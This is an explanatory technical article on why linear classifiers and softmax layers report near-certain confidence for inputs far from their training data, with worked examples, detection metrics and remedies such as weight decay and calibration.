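# Why linear classifiers grow more confident far from their training data, and what squashing and calibration can do about it

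## What is a confidence score, and what makes an input unfamiliar?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers also report a confidence, a number up to 1 that people read as the probability that the assignment is right. In linear classifiers, which are among the simplest kinds, confidence rises with the input's distance from a flat boundary between the classes. They can therefore report confidence near 1 for inputs that resemble nothing in their training data. Most neural network classifiers end in a linear classifier, so they share some of this problem.

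Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small neural network to tell photographs of cars from photographs of trucks, then gave it clear photographs of dogs. The network labelled the dogs as trucks with very high confidence. The spread of confidence values was nearly identical to the spread for real trucks, so no rule based on confidence could have told the two apart. Training had rewarded only features that separate trucks from cars, not features that separate either from dogs.

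A clerical error is enough to cause the same failure in a hospital. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2022) describes a possible case in which a patient has X-rays of several body parts, someone mixes up the labels, and the knee X-ray goes to the software that looks for lung disease. A model trained only on chest X-rays will report lung disease in the knee. If the hospital uses such reports to decide whose scan a doctor reads first, a patient with a collapsed lung may have to wait longer.

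### From score to confidence

A linear classifier takes an input as a list of numbers, x, which might be pixel brightnesses or laboratory values. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s = w·x + b

The result s is the score, or logit. With two classes, a positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line if each input has two numbers, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane in general. The weight norm is the length of the weight vector w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the score by the weight norm gives the input's signed distance from the boundary.

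A linear classifier with weights of 3 and 4 and a constant of −10 has a weight norm of 5, so an input's distance from the boundary is its absolute score divided by 5. The input (2, 1) scores 0 and lies on the boundary, (2, 2) scores 4 and lies 0.8 units away, and (10, 10) scores 60 and lies 12 units away. Moving farther in the same direction raises the score without limit.

A probability does have one, so a further function must squeeze the score into the range from 0 to 1. For two classes this is usually the sigmoid:

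σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The sigmoid function turns a score of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a score of 4 into 0.982, and a score of 60 into a number within 10^-26 of 1. The confidence is the probability of the more likely class. Two classifiers can assign the same label to every input but with different confidence. For example, halving the two weights and the constant would leave the boundary where it was, but the input (2, 2) would then score 2 instead of 4, and its confidence would drop to 0.88.

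With more than two classes, the classifier computes one score per class and the softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_K))

Here K is the number of classes, and the confidence is the largest of the K probabilities. The boundary between two classes lies where their scores are equal. For K = 2, the softmax is the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores.

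Because the softmax probabilities add up to 1 across the K known classes, none is left for "none of these", and confidence cannot fall below 1/K. With only cars and trucks, the minimum is 0.5. The softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −20 and −24 give the same confidence as scores of 4 and 0, 0.982, even though two strongly negative scores might seem like evidence against both classes. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, a study of a three-class model for emergency departments, notes that a picture of deep vein thrombosis would still be assigned to one of the three classes. Wollek and colleagues instead gave their chest model a separate sigmoid for each of fourteen diseases and one for "no finding". All fifteen outputs could in principle be low at once, but the model was trained only on chest X-rays, so it was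 not trained to make them low for a knee.

Several common methods have this linear form. Logistic regression applies a sigmoid to a linear score, with weights chosen to make the training labels as probable as possible. A linear support vector machine uses the same kind of score, but its weights are chosen to leave a wide margin between the classes. It gives no probability unless a sigmoid or similar function is fitted to its scores. In a neural network, the earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer computes one linear score per class from them. Distance from the boundary is then measured in terms of these features, and may not match how similar inputs look to a person. For example, a dog's features may fall among those of trucks, even though the two look nothing alike.

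### Three kinds of test input

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar, if it comes from any other. The terms describe the input's source rather than its location. A rare member of the training population can lie far from the rest, and an OOD input can lie among the training examples, as the dogs did.

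A single medical model can receive every kind of input that matters here. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to tell melanoma from ordinary moles.

- **Ordinary test data** are held-out images from the same source as the training images. They tell developers what accuracy to expect.
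- **Shifted data that still have a correct label** came, in this study, from a remote dermatology service at a veterans' hospital. Each picture showed either a melanoma or a mole, but nobody had weeded out the poor ones. A representative model got 77.2% of them right, where its results on held-out images had suggested 90.7%.
- **Inputs for which no class is correct** were pictures of keratoses, skin growths that are neither moles nor melanomas. The model's confidence on them was lower than on moles, as one would hope, but statistically indistinguishable from its confidence on melanomas.

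Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the labels valid. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then run at night. Semantic shift is the arrival of new classes. Researchers disagree about which of these counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution, arguing that the classifier should be able to handle them. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) count any change in the distribution of inputs as OOD. This definition suits their models, which predicted whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Every patient has a correct label and a third class is unlikely to appear, but a newborn is still a very unfamiliar input for a model trained on adults.

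Whichever terms are used, the two kinds of input call for different outputs. For the night-time photograph, the best outcome is a correct label with a confidence that reflects the poorer light. Low confidence on every dark image would be a nuisance. For the dog, neither label is correct, so the best a two-class model can do is give a confidence near 0.5 or have some separate way of refusing. Results on one kind of shift are therefore weak evidence about the other, and a claim that a method "detects OOD inputs" means little unless we know which inputs it was tested on.

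### Two kinds of overconfidence

A classifier is calibrated over a population of inputs if 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. It is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

A classifier can be overconfident even on familiar data. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of when to trust an image classifier, the network's average confidence on 1,000 images was 0.981, while its accuracy was 92.4%, a gap of about six percentage points. This gap is easy to find because the images have correct labels, so the mistakes can be counted.

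A classifier can be overconfident on unfamiliar data even if it is not overconfident on familiar data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on handwritten digits in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. On new digits, its average confidence was 0.991 and its accuracy was 99.5%, so a test on digits alone would have shown no overconfidence on average. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 0.1, and no digit is a correct label for a picture of a shirt. Yet the network's average confidence was 0.821 on handwritten letters and 0.654 on pictures of clothing.

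The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) warns that calibration on in-distribution data still only weakly predicts behaviour under distribution shift. In an extreme form of this problem, called far-away overconfidence, confidence approaches 1 as an input moves ever further from the training data.

The two kinds of overconfidence correspond to two reasons for being unsure. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates them with handwritten digits. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 is hard to classify because the classes overlap. People write both digits that way, and more examples of the same sort would not settle which one this is. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. A picture of clothing is hard to classify because the training data contained nothing like it. This is epistemic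 uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge and could be reduced with the right data.

A softmax layer can learn to express the overlap between classes by giving the ambiguous scrawl similar scores for 1 and 7, which puts the scrawl near the boundary. But Pearce and colleagues point out that the layer by itself does not lower its confidence when an input lies far from the training data. The same confidence score has to express both kinds of doubt, but training fits it only to the overlap.

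Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as either, depending on the model and the features. An illegible digit, for instance, might become legible if a tablet had recorded the order of the pen strokes. Still, the distinction explains why low confidence is so ambiguous. A photograph may deserve low confidence because it contains several objects, even if it is entirely familiar.

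### How researchers score detection

The simplest way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to set a confidence threshold, accept inputs above it and flag the rest as unfamiliar. Researchers commonly use three numbers to measure how well this works. Suppose four familiar inputs receive confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and four unfamiliar ones receive 0.97, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55.

Mean maximum confidence is the average confidence over a set of inputs. For the unfamiliar set it is 0.73, and lower would be better.

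AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. The four familiar and four unfamiliar inputs form sixteen pairs. The familiar value 0.99 is higher than all four unfamiliar values, 0.95 and 0.90 are each higher than three, and 0.70 is higher than two. The familiar input therefore has the higher confidence in twelve of the sixteen pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

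The false positive rate (FPR) at a 95% true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. With only four familiar inputs, the threshold has to accept all of them, so it is 0.70. Two of the four unfamiliar inputs also pass, so the rate is 0.5.

AUROC and the false positive rate depend only on the order of the confidences, while mean maximum confidence depends on their size, so the measures can give very different impressions of the same classifier. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91%, which is far too high to be a sensible probability. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits mostly scored even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a linear classifier that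 sorted film reviews into positive and negative. On reviews of consumer products, its average confidence was only 62%, and the AUROC was 95%. The low average confidence shows that an input can be unfamiliar without lying far from the boundary.

Medical images gave worse results. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network to tell enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs and tested it on X-rays of fractures. Confidence separated the familiar images from the unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.678. When the classes were another pair of lung conditions and the unfamiliar images showed fractures and pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.458, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The unfamiliar images tended to receive higher confidence than the familiar ones.

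A classifier can also have a respectable AUROC and a high false positive rate. When Hein and colleagues tested a network trained on ten kinds of everyday photograph against pictures of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.850, but a threshold that kept 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Newer and larger networks have only partly improved on this. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested fourteen image models, some pre-trained on very large collections, against three sets of unfamiliar images. At the same 95% setting, the models accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

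## Why does a linear classifier's score keep rising away from the boundary?

A linear score has the same slope everywhere. Start at any input x₀ and move a distance t in the direction u, where u is a vector of length 1. The score at the new point is

s(t) = w·(x₀ + t·u) + b = s(0) + t(w·u)

Each unit of travel in direction u changes the score by the same amount, w·u. The training data determine w and b, but once training ends, the score no longer depends on where those data lay.

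If w·u is positive, the score rises without limit. If it is negative, the score falls without limit, so the input eventually crosses the boundary and the classifier assigns it to the other class with growing confidence. The score stays constant only if w·u is zero, when u runs parallel to the boundary. The signed distance from the boundary changes by t·cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and u.

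Confidence then climbs towards 1 very quickly. For a large score s,

1 − σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^s) ≈ e^(−s)

so every extra unit of score divides the remaining doubt by about 2.7.

Suppose two classes are centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the classifier has w = (2, 0) and b = 0. The boundary is then the vertical line x₁ = 0, and the score is 2x₁. The confidence is 0.881 at the centre of the right-hand class, where x₁ = 1, and 0.9975 at x₁ = 3. At x₁ = 10 it is within about 2 billionths of 1, although that point is nine units from the nearest class centre. These can be the correct probabilities if the classes have the right shape, as the next section explains. The second coordinate has no effect, so the confidence at (1, 1000) is still 0.881, even though that point is much farther from both class centres than (10, 0) is.

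Directions like the one from the origin to (1, 1000) are rare in the plane. If we travel a distance t from the origin in a random direction, confidence stays below 99% only if the score stays between −4.6 and 4.6. About 15% of directions meet that condition at t = 10, 1.5% at t = 100 and 0.15% at t = 1,000. These directions form a thin wedge on either side of the boundary, whose angle shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. The same happens for any confidence level below 100%, any starting point and any fixed number of dimensions, as long as w is not zero.

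### Several classes

With more than two classes, the score differences that the softmax uses are themselves linear scores. The lead of class k over class j has the weight vector w_k − w_j. The probability of class k is

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−(s_k − s_j)))

where the sum runs over all the other classes j. Along a ray in direction u, the class with the largest w_k·u eventually overtakes the rest. From then on its lead over each rival keeps growing at a steady rate, and its probability tends to 1. The exceptions are directions in which two or more classes tie for the largest value, since those classes go on sharing the probability between them.

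For example, three classes might have the weight vectors (2, 0), (−1, 1.7) and (−1, −1.7), with no constant terms. At the point (t, 0), the first class's score is 3t higher than each of the others. Its confidence is 0.91 at t = 1 and 0.9998 at t = 3.

The easiest way to travel along a ray is to multiply the input by a number. Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017), in *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling*, proved that multiplying all the scores by any factor above 1 raises the largest softmax probability. In a linear classifier without constants, multiplying the input has exactly this effect. They illustrated the problem with a photograph and an image network of the time, VGG-16. When they multiplied the pixel values by 0.7, the confidence was 0.879. The original photograph got 0.925, and a version multiplied by 1.3 got 0.969. (That network is not linear, but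 a later section describes a proof that a large family of networks behaves similarly far from the data.)

For two inputs on the same ray from the origin, the longer vector gets higher confidence. Subramanya and colleagues overstate this when they say that longer input vectors always get higher confidence than shorter ones. In the two-class example, (1, 1000) is a much longer vector than (3, 0) but gets lower confidence.

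### Why distance counts for less in high dimensions

Two-dimensional drawings exaggerate how fast confidence rises in a random direction. The squared components of a unit vector u add to 1, so in d dimensions each averages 1/d. The component of u along w is therefore typically about 1/√d, and w·u about ‖w‖/√d.

With d = 10,000, a weight norm of 2 and t = 100, the score changes by only about 100 × 2/100 = 2 in a typical direction. Starting from the boundary, that gives a confidence of around 88%. About 98% of directions leave the confidence below 99%, compared with 1.5% at the same distance in two dimensions. Moving 100 units along w would change the score by 200. The limit still holds, but the distance must grow to about 10,000 units before only 2% of directions leave the confidence below 99%.

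With images, it may be impossible to move indefinitely far from the boundary, because pixel values are bounded. If a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, no other picture can be more than 100 units away from it. Pearce and colleagues, who warn that low-dimensional drawings mislead people about softmax confidence, therefore use "far" to mean unfamiliar collections of images with ordinary pixel values. On such data, the change in score depends on how much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images lies along w.

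The same square root appears in research on robustness to noise. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that a linear classifier can withstand random noise about √d times larger than the smallest shift that changes its label, which runs along w towards the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the result to several classes and to an intermediate case, in which someone picks the worst shift from a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor is then about √(d/m). With 10,000 dimensions, it drops from 100 for purely random noise to 10 when someone can pick the worst shift from a 100-dimensional subspace.

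Real unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data in systematic directions, not random ones. New lighting or a different scanner changes many pixels together, and the combined change may have a large component along w or hardly any. The product reviews in the previous section, for example, mostly lay near the film-review classifier's boundary. Brightening a photograph, by contrast, moves it away from the origin along the same ray and magnifies the score it already had.

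### How training steepens the slope

The weight norm sets how much the score rises per unit of distance from the boundary, and ordinary training tends to increase it. Logistic regression fits its weights by minimising the logistic loss, which for each training example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a score s, this is log(1 + e^(−ys)).

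Suppose the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some hyperplane has every training example on its correct side. Doubling w and b leaves this hyperplane in place but doubles every score, so the loss on every example falls. Doubling them again lowers the loss further, so no finite set of weights is best. Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026) note in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* that the loss approaches its lowest value only along rays going to infinity.

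The two-class example shows this if its training set is just the two centres. A weight norm of 2 gives a loss of 0.127 per example, a norm of 4 gives 0.018, and a norm of 10 gives 0.00005. All three classifiers have the same boundary, but their confidences at x₁ = 1 are 0.881, 0.982 and 0.99995.

In practice training stops at some finite point, so it matters how fast the norm grows. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked this out for gradient descent, the standard procedure of repeatedly adjusting the weights by a small step that lowers the loss. They wrote the classifier without a separate constant and proved that after t steps

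w(t) = ŵ·log t + a remainder that grows far more slowly

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. It points in the direction with the widest margin, as in a support vector machine. Its length is 1 divided by that margin, so the norm grows faster when the gap between the classes is narrow.

The logarithm comes from the shape of the loss. Once an example has a large correct score s, its contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−s), so each additional unit of score takes about 2.7 times as long to gain as the one before. In the example with two training points and small steps, reaching a norm of 4 takes about seven times as long as reaching 2, and reaching 10 takes about 2,600 times as long. The norm never stops growing, but a long training run adds much less to it than growth at the early rate would.

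Soudry and colleagues proved the same kind of growth for softmax classifiers with several classes. They also trained an image network without any penalty on its weights and tracked the norm of its last, linear layer. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, the norm doubled from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, which alone gave no reason to stop training, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because the network had grown more confident in its remaining mistakes, so each one added more to the loss.

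Training data can be separable even when the classes themselves are not. If the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as examples, some weight vector will fit any labels, even random ones. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. They proved that if gradient descent runs forever, the average squared gap between predicted and true probabilities stays above a positive constant, and the expected loss on new data grows without limit. Stopping at the right moment avoids both problems, and the predicted probabilities then approach the true ones as the training set grows. Their proof uses the true weights to choose when to stop, so it shows that a good stopping point exists but doesn't give a practical way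 to find it.

The data can also be separable when examples outnumber weights. In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) found that in one setting with very noisy labels, the data were separable whenever there were fewer than about 2.4 examples per weight. In that case, with no penalty on the weights, a prediction of 75% meant a true probability of 50%. When the norm of the weights is enormous, only inputs almost exactly on the boundary receive a confidence as low as 75%, and for those inputs both labels are about equally likely.

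### Overconfidence when the model is correct

If a logistic model generated the labels, enough data will rule out separation, and a finite best set of weights will then exist. But its norm still tends to be too large if the number of weights is a sizeable fraction of the number of examples.

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 observations of 800 variables, with labels drawn from a true logistic model. The fitted coefficients were about 1.5 times too large, although under classical theory they should be roughly right on average, and five observations per variable would satisfy some textbook rules of thumb. That inflation alone would turn a true probability of 0.90 into a prediction of 0.96. The simulated variables were independent, but Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE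 in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, proved that the upward bias also occurs with correlated Gaussian variables.

A linear classifier with many weights can partly fit chance patterns in the training labels. This makes the training examples look easier to separate than new ones will be, so a longer weight vector lowers the training loss. In the extreme case, where the training data are separable, nothing limits the vector's length.

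The fitted weights also point in a slightly wrong direction, and this causes overconfidence of its own. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, derived an exact formula that separates the two effects. Let w* be the true weights, ŵ now the fitted ones, and θ the angle between them. For standard Gaussian inputs with a fitted score of s, the true share of positive labels is the average of

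σ( (‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖)·cos θ·s + ‖w*‖·sin θ·Z )

over a standard normal variable Z. The first term shrinks the score if the fitted norm is too large or the direction is off. The second stands for the part of the true score that the fitted weights miss, because it varies at right angles to them. It averages zero, but it still matters. The sigmoid flattens as it nears 1, so for a positive score a push upwards adds less probability than an equal push downwards removes.

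Suppose the true weight vector has norm 2, the fitted one has norm 2.5, and the angle between them is 30 degrees. Only about 78% of the inputs given a 90% probability of being positive are actually positive. Correcting the fitted norm to 2 raises this to about 83%, which is still too low. A classifier with a tilted boundary should be less confident than the true model, so its weight vector needs to be shorter than the true one.

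Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, calculated how much shorter the weight vector should be when its direction is wrong, for two Gaussian classes of equal size and shape. The weight norm, adjusted for the spread of the inputs, is the model's "confidence level", and it should equal an "expertise level" that depends on how well the fitted direction matches the true one. If the two classes in the running example are round Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1, the ideal weight norm is 2 when the direction is right and 2·cos 30°, or 1.73, when the boundary is tilted by 30 degrees. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, based a correction on the same angle between the fitted and true directions, and showed how to estimate that angle without knowing the true weights. When the two directions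 are at right angles, their corrected classifier gives every input the same uninformative probability.

Bai and colleagues also proved that the overconfidence appears at every prediction between 50% and 100%. For large samples, it is roughly proportional to d/n, the number of weights divided by the number of examples. Classical theory, which keeps the number of weights fixed as the data grow, predicts that overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely. In simulations with 100 weights and between 400 and 10,000 examples, the classifier was overconfident throughout, and most overconfident with the fewest examples.

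These results assume Gaussian inputs, and photographs aren't Gaussian, so Bai and colleagues also fitted a five-class logistic regression to 25,000 small photographs, each described by 3,072 numbers. It was overconfident on the real labels. It was even more overconfident when they replaced those labels with random ones drawn from a fitted logistic model, so that the labels came from a model of the right form. Overconfidence isn't inevitable in such classifiers, though. When they replaced the sigmoid with a curve that bends upwards just above zero, they found slight underconfidence, but only for predictions between 50% and 51%.

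All of these errors concern new inputs from the same source as the training data. They also increase overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, because a classifier whose slope is 1.5 times too steep reaches any given confidence at two thirds of the correct distance from the boundary.

### What weight decay changes

The usual way to limit the norm is weight decay, also called L2 regularisation. Training then minimises the average loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ sets the penalty's strength. Doubling the weights no longer always helps, because the penalty quadruples while the loss can't fall below zero. The best weights are therefore finite even when the data are separable.

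With the two class centres as the only training points, the best weight norm is the one at which λ‖w‖ equals 1 − σ(‖w‖). Solving this for four values of λ gives:

| Penalty λ | Weight norm | Confidence at x₁ = 1 | Distance at which confidence reaches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 0.995 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.966 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.837 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 17.2 |

Stopping early has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues compared gradient descent after t steps of size η to weight decay of strength λ = 1/(ηt). For a wide class of problems and at every stopping time, the norm under early stopping is between 0.585 and 3.415 times the norm under weight decay, and the two weight vectors are at most 45 degrees apart. These bounds are loose.

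The right amount of weight decay (λ) is hard to choose. Clarté and colleagues found that logistic regression goes from overconfident to underconfident as λ increases. They compared two common ways to choose λ, by held-out error rate and by held-out loss. Both gave almost the same accuracy, but choosing by loss usually gave much less overconfidence, though the order reversed when data were plentiful and labels noisy. This fits the geometry, since the error rate depends only on where the boundary lies, not on the length of the weight vector. Bai and colleagues add that a penalty improves calibration only if it shortens the weight vector without turning it too far from the true direction.

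For any finite λ, unless the weights are exactly zero, the score still rises along every ray that is not parallel to the boundary, and confidence still tends to 1. Weight decay sets one slope for all inputs, so it cannot lower confidence on remote inputs without also lowering it on familiar ones. In the running example, keeping confidence below 90% at x₁ = 10 would require a weight norm of less than 0.22, and confidence at the centre of the class would then be at most 55%.

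## When is near-certainty far from the boundary the right answer?

If both classes are round Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1, the running example's near-certainty at x₁ = 10 is correct, even though the point is far from both class centres, and a less confident prediction would be wrong.

### How two bell curves produce a sigmoid

Call the classes L (left) and R (right). Write p(x|R) for the density of class R at x, meaning how thickly its members lie there, and P(R) for its share of all inputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input at x belongs to R is

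P(R|x) = p(x|R)P(R) / [p(x|R)P(R) + p(x|L)P(L)]

Dividing top and bottom by the numerator turns this into a sigmoid:

P(R|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)), where a = log [p(x|R)P(R) / (p(x|L)P(L))]

For any two classes, the quantity a is the log-odds. The sigmoid therefore means little unless a has a simple form, as the textbook chapter *Linear Models for Classification* notes.

Gaussian classes supply one. With a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre. For equally common classes centred at −1 and 1,

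a = −(x₁ − 1)²/2 + (x₁ + 1)²/2 = 2x₁

The x₁² terms cancel because the two classes have the same spread, leaving exactly the running example's score. The second coordinate drops out because both classes have the same distribution along it.

In general, w = Σ⁻¹(μ_R − μ_L), where μ_R and μ_L are the class centres and Σ is the classes' shared covariance matrix. The proportion of the population in each class affects only the constant b. If R made up 1% of inputs instead of half, the boundary would move from 0 to about 2.3, but the slope would stay the same and confidence at x₁ = 10 would still exceed 99.9999%.

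Classes other than Gaussians can also have linear log-odds. *Linear Models for Classification* derives the same form for independent yes/no features, and for any family of densities of the form h(x)·g(λ)·e^(λ·x), with a different λ for each class. All the classes share h(x), so it cancels. Poisson counts belong to this family. If one kind of machine averages two faults a week and another averages four, each extra fault in a week adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the log-odds in favour of the second kind, however many came before it.

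A classifier with linear scores need not have Gaussian classes, so the derivation doesn't work in reverse. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) treats the match as a hint that training a softmax classifier might produce Gaussian classes. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) disagrees, and gives a simple example of a softmax classifier that works on data such Gaussians describe badly.

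### How the answer depends on the tails

The table gives the correct probability of class R for five pairs of equally common classes centred at −1 and 1. The pairs differ only in their shape along x₁.

| Shape of the classes | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 3 | x₁ = 10 | x₁ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, both with standard deviation 1 | 0.881 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian, L 10% wider | 0.852 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
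| Gaussian, L twice as wide | 0.767 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Laplace, both with scale 1 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Cauchy, both with scale 1 | 0.833 | 0.773 | 0.598 | 0.510 |

When the Gaussians have different spreads, the squared terms no longer cancel and the log-odds become quadratic. The wider class is then more probable far from both centres, on both sides. If L is twice as wide as R, R is more probable only for x₁ between about −0.24 and 3.57. An input at x₁ = 10 almost certainly belongs to L, even though R's centre is closer, but a linear classifier would be nearly certain that it belongs to R.

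The Laplace density falls off as e^(−|x − centre|/scale), more slowly than a Gaussian. With both scales equal to 1, the log-odds are |x₁ + 1| − |x₁ − 1|. They equal 2x₁ between the centres and stay at ±2 beyond them, so the correct probability for either class never exceeds 88.1%, however remote the input. They level off only because the scales are equal. The general formula in *Solutions for homework 1*, from a Columbia University course on pattern recognition, implies that with unequal scales the log-odds grow without limit in favour of the wider class, again on both sides.

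Cauchy tails are heavier still. The density is proportional to 1/(1 + (x − centre)²), so the odds in favour of R are

(1 + (x₁ + 1)²) / (1 + (x₁ − 1)²)

The probability peaks at 0.854 near x₁ = 1.4 and then falls back towards 0.5. The Cauchy distribution is a special case of Student's t-distribution. *A t-distribution based operator for enhancing out of distribution robustness* (2020) uses the t-distribution to derive a replacement for the sigmoid, because the ordinary sigmoid stays high far from both class centres.

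Subramanya and colleagues call it "fundamentally flawed" to read confidence off an input's distance from the boundary, because a point at infinity is about equally far from every class. This objection is right for Cauchy classes but wrong for Gaussians with equal variances, because their odds depend on different comparisons of the distances. The point x₁ = 1,000 is 999 units from one centre and 1,001 from the other. The ratio of these distances is almost 1, their difference is 2, and their squares differ by 4,000. Cauchy odds depend on something close to the ratio of the squares, Laplace odds on the difference of the distances, and Gaussian odds on the difference of the squares. Subramanya and colleagues propose fitting a Gaussian with its own variances to each class and applying Bayes' rule, but this doesn't give 50% at infinity either. In most directions it leads to certainty about whichever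 class is widest in that direction.

### Why training data rarely settle the matter

Between the two centres, the equal Gaussians and the equal Laplace classes have the same log-odds, 2x₁, so no number of labels collected there can show which case applies. Yet the correct confidence at x₁ = 10 is 88.1% for the Laplace classes and almost 100% for the Gaussians.

Small differences in spread are also hard to detect. With 100 examples per class, sampling error alone commonly makes one class look 10% wider than the other. But if L really is 10% wider, the correct answer changes from R to L at about x₁ = 21.

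The positions of the training inputs hold more information than the labels. About 6% of a Cauchy class lies more than ten units from its centre, so a few hundred examples would be enough to show that the class is Cauchy. Logistic regression doesn't use this information because it fits only the probability of the label given the input. *Linear Models for Classification* presents this as a way to fit fewer parameters. With 100 features, logistic regression has 100 weights, while a model with two Gaussians, a shared covariance and a class proportion has 5,251 parameters.

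Even a model of the densities can miss a rare component. Suppose that one in a thousand members of each class is a corrupted record, equally likely to land anywhere between −100 and 100, and the rest follow the equal Gaussians. At x₁ = 3 the corrupted records hardly matter, and the probability of R is still 0.997. At x₁ = 10 they outnumber genuine members by trillions to one in both classes, so the correct probability is 0.500. A training set with 100 examples of each class has an 82% chance of containing no corrupted records.

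Forensic scientists face the same problem when they report how strongly a voice recording or a glass fragment points to a suspect. They use the likelihood ratio, which is the density of the evidence if it came from the suspect divided by its density if it came from someone else. Morrison and Poh observe in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* that a very large ratio arises only when the evidence lies in the tail of at least one distribution. Tails contain few samples, so the density estimates behind very large ratios are the least reliable.

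Morrison and Poh simulated two Gaussian classes just like those in the running example. They drew 1,000 training sets with ten examples of each class and fitted equal-variance Gaussians to each set. The fitted log-odds lines fanned out around the true one. The model had the right form in every case, but errors in the slope caused errors in the log-odds that grew with distance.

They also tried averaging over the means and variances that are plausible given the training data, which turns each Gaussian into a t-distribution. If the ten examples per class have means of −1 and 1 and a pooled variance of 1, their formula gives a probability that peaks at 0.982 near x₁ = 4.8 and then falls, to 0.958 at x₁ = 10 and 0.594 at x₁ = 100. This fall is welcome to someone worried about unfamiliar inputs, but Morrison and Poh count it as a defect because in their setting a higher score should mean stronger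 evidence.

### What the ratio leaves out

Under the equal Gaussians, the density at x₁ = 10 is about 10^-18 for R and about 2 × 10^-27 for L. Such an input should practically never occur, since only about one member of R in 10^19 would lie that far to the right. But the probability of R depends only on the ratio of the two densities, which is about 500 million to one and would be the same if both densities were a trillion times larger. The common factor cancels, just as h(x) did in the log-odds.

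The probability of R is therefore conditional on the input belonging to L or R. If it does belong to one of them, near-certainty is reasonable at x₁ = 10. But near-certainty does not show that the input belongs to either class, and people who read a confidence score usually want to know that as well as which class is more likely.

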